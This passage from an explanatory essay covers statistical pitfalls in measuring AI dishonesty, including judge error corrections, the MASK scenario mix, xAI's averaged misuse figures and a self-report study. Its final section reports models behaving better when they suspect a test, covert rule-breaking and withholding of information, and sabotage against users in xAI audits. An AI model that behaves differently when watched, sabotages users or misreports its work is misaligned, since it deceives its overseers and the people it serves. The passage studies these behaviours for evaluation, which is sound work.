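where $\bar y$ is the lying rate according to the human labels, and the two $\hat p$ terms are the judge's flag rates on the test responses and the labelled responses. If the judge flags more of the test responses than of the labelled ones, the estimate goes up. The method chooses $\lambda$ to reduce the variance, so a judge that can't tell lies from honest responses gets almost no weight.

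A related method uses the judge's verdicts to predict the human labels, then adds the average prediction error on the labelled responses. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared this method with the others and, according to Fiedler, found that it and PPI++ were more precise than Rogan–Gladen. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead offers a maximum-likelihood estimate that constrains how bad the judge can be.

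### When the judge treats systems differently

Because labelling is expensive, evaluators may measure a judge's error rates once and use them for every system. This can put systems in the wrong order. Suppose system A lies 2% of the time and system B 1%, and the judge catches 90% of the lies of both. It wrongly flags 3% of A's honest responses but 6% of B's, perhaps because B phrases things unusually. The reported rates are then 4.7% for A and 6.8% for B. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 2.0% and 4.4%, so B still looks worse. The correction also widens the gap from 2.1 to 2.4 percentage points, because it subtracts the same amount from both rates and then divides by $s-f$, which is less than 1.

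Fiedler found the same failure in real data. The study measured correctness rather than honesty, but the formulas are the same. It compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro questions. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets, when Mistral Large was the judge.

| Method | Biology (true lead +4.8) | Mathematics (true lead +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
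| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, $s-f$ was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using shared error rates for both models put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. Using separate error rates avoided that mistake, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead.

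Fiedler recommends publishing $s-f$ for each system, with an interval for the difference between systems. A large difference is a clear warning against using a shared correction, but the correction can also mislead when the difference is small. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, and the shared correction still gave Qwen a false lead.

The same problem makes small differences between very honest systems hard to interpret. Grok 4.5's reported dishonesty rate is 0.67%, so the scoring wrongly flagged at most about 0.7% of its honest responses. Grok 4.6's higher rate of 1.90% could reflect more lies or more false flags.

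### The mix of temptations

Even with a perfect judge, a lying rate depends on how much weight each kind of situation has in the test. MASK's private set has the following shares.

| Type of scenario | Share of items |
|---|---|
| The prompt supplies facts and encourages a false account of them | 27.0% |
| Pressure to deny widely known facts | 20.6% |
| Continuing a draft that contains falsehoods | 20.6% |
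| Producing disinformation on request | 12.4% |
| Repeating an earlier falsehood | 11.0% |
| Inventing or altering statistics | 8.4% |

Suppose a system lies in half of the statistics scenarios and in 1% of all the others. Its average lying rate is 5.1%, which gives it a MASK score of 94.9%, close to the best on the leaderboard. A system that lies 5.1% of the time in every type of scenario gets the same score, but a company that wants an assistant to write financial reports should much prefer the second system. With equal weights for the six types, the first system's average lying rate would be 9.2%.

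In the original study, no type of scenario accounted for a disproportionate share of the lies when results were averaged over the models. A single model could still have a weakness in one type. Finding this takes more items, since a type that makes up 8.4% of 500 examples has only 42, and a rate of 50% on 42 items has a standard error of nearly eight percentage points.

MASK's scenarios also put much more pressure on a system to lie than everyday use does. Scale Labs reports that people wrote the prompts to get lies from seven particular models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The result therefore estimates how often a system lies under that kind of pressure, not in everyday use.

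MASK combines its scenarios into one score, while xAI and Anthropic publish separate figures for different kinds of dishonesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations* lists Mythos Preview's score of 95.4% on MASK beside 80.0% on a test of whether the model rejects false premises. (Anthropic had made the false-premise test harder, so its scores are not comparable with those in earlier system cards.) Grok 4.20 changed its answer in 4% of cases on one test of *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users. The rate was 35% on another test, which compares its responses to users with opposite beliefs. Averaging the two rates would give about 20%, which describes neither behaviour.

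An average can also fall while one of its parts gets much worse. xAI measured how often its models cooperated with misuse in three settings.

| Setting | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33% | 14% |
| Agent with tools | 24% | 18% |
| With system instructions that encourage misuse | 20% | 32% |
| Average of the three | 26% | 21% |

xAI attributes the rise in the third setting to Grok 4.20's greater tendency to follow system instructions. The average alone would have shown only an improvement.

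A release rule based on an average has the same weakness. According to the forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI's risk framework set a limit of 50% on the dishonesty rate. A system that lied in every scenario where the prompt supplied the facts, but in no others, would pass with a rate of 27%. The week after publishing the framework, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, whose rate was 71.9%. xAI argued that this was not a serious concern because the model was meant for programming. That is a reasonable objection to MASK's mix of scenarios, but it is also a reason to test for lies that matter in programming, such as claiming that a program works when its tests have failed. xAI now calls the MASK rate "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

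### Asking models about themselves

A questionnaire doesn't need scenarios, and its results can be very stable. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models 300 items about their own behaviour, such as how readily they refuse requests, and repeated every item 30 times. The items measured five traits, and the models' scores on each were almost identical across runs, with correlations of at least 0.965.

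Contreras then collected 2,500 responses from the same models to ordinary requests. Three judge models rated all the responses, and 151 people rated a sample. The models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). The human and judge ratings had an average correlation of 0.51, so they reflected some of the same differences between models.

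The clearest mismatch was in guardedness, or how cautious a model is. People rated this trait more reliably than any other, but their ratings had a correlation of −0.14 with how the models described themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Only verbosity showed much agreement, with a correlation of 0.40, but the interval included zero.

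Averaging thirty repetitions removed nearly all the random error from the self-reports, but the averages precisely measured how models describe themselves rather than how they behave. Using judge models instead of human raters could have hidden this problem for responsiveness, because self-reported responsiveness had a correlation of 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ones. Contreras treats this difference as suggestive because it rests on 25 models and a single, barely significant test.

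The human ratings were noisy, so even a perfect questionnaire would have reached correlations of only 0.55 to 0.78 with them, which is still far above 0.09. The study did not measure honesty, and a wrong self-description is not necessarily a lie, because a model may lack accurate information about its own habits. For the same reason, evaluators shouldn't treat a model's claim to be honest as a measurement of its honesty.

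### Systems that suspect a test

A person who knows that an inspector is watching may behave better than usual, and a model may do the same if it recognises a test. Suppose a system lies in 5% of its responses when it suspects nothing and never lies when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a share $a$ of the runs, and never in real use, the expected reported rate is

$$(1-a)\times 5\%.$$

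If the same scenarios arouse suspicion every time, repeating them leaves this bias unchanged. The bias also grows if newer systems recognise tests more often. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that the share of cases in which a model said it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. In the example, that increase would lower the reported lying rate from 4.9% to 4.0%, although the system would lie to real users as often as before.

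Counting such remarks gives only a minimum for $a$, because a model can suspect a test without saying so. In xAI's automated safety audits, Grok 4 voiced suspicion 10% of the time, Grok 4.1 8%, and Grok 4.20 9%. Their rates of sabotage against users were 23%, 22%, and 14%, respectively. Voiced suspicion hardly changed, so it can't explain the fall in sabotage, but xAI notes that unspoken awareness remains possible.

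Models probably become suspicious more often in artificial scenarios, which may also prompt less dishonesty, so comparing runs with and without voiced suspicion doesn't isolate the effect of suspicion. Stronger evidence comes from changing the model's awareness while keeping the scenario the same. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported such causal evidence: models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested than when they were not. Covert actions include secretly breaking rules and withholding information, whereas MASK counts only explicit false statements, so the result doesn't show how much awareness changes a MASK score.

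The effect on MASK could even be the opposite. A model that recognises a scenario as an exercise may treat a false press statement as harmless fiction and write one it would refuse to write for a real company. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving out obviously fictional scenarios and placeholder names such as "John Doe" and "ABC Company".
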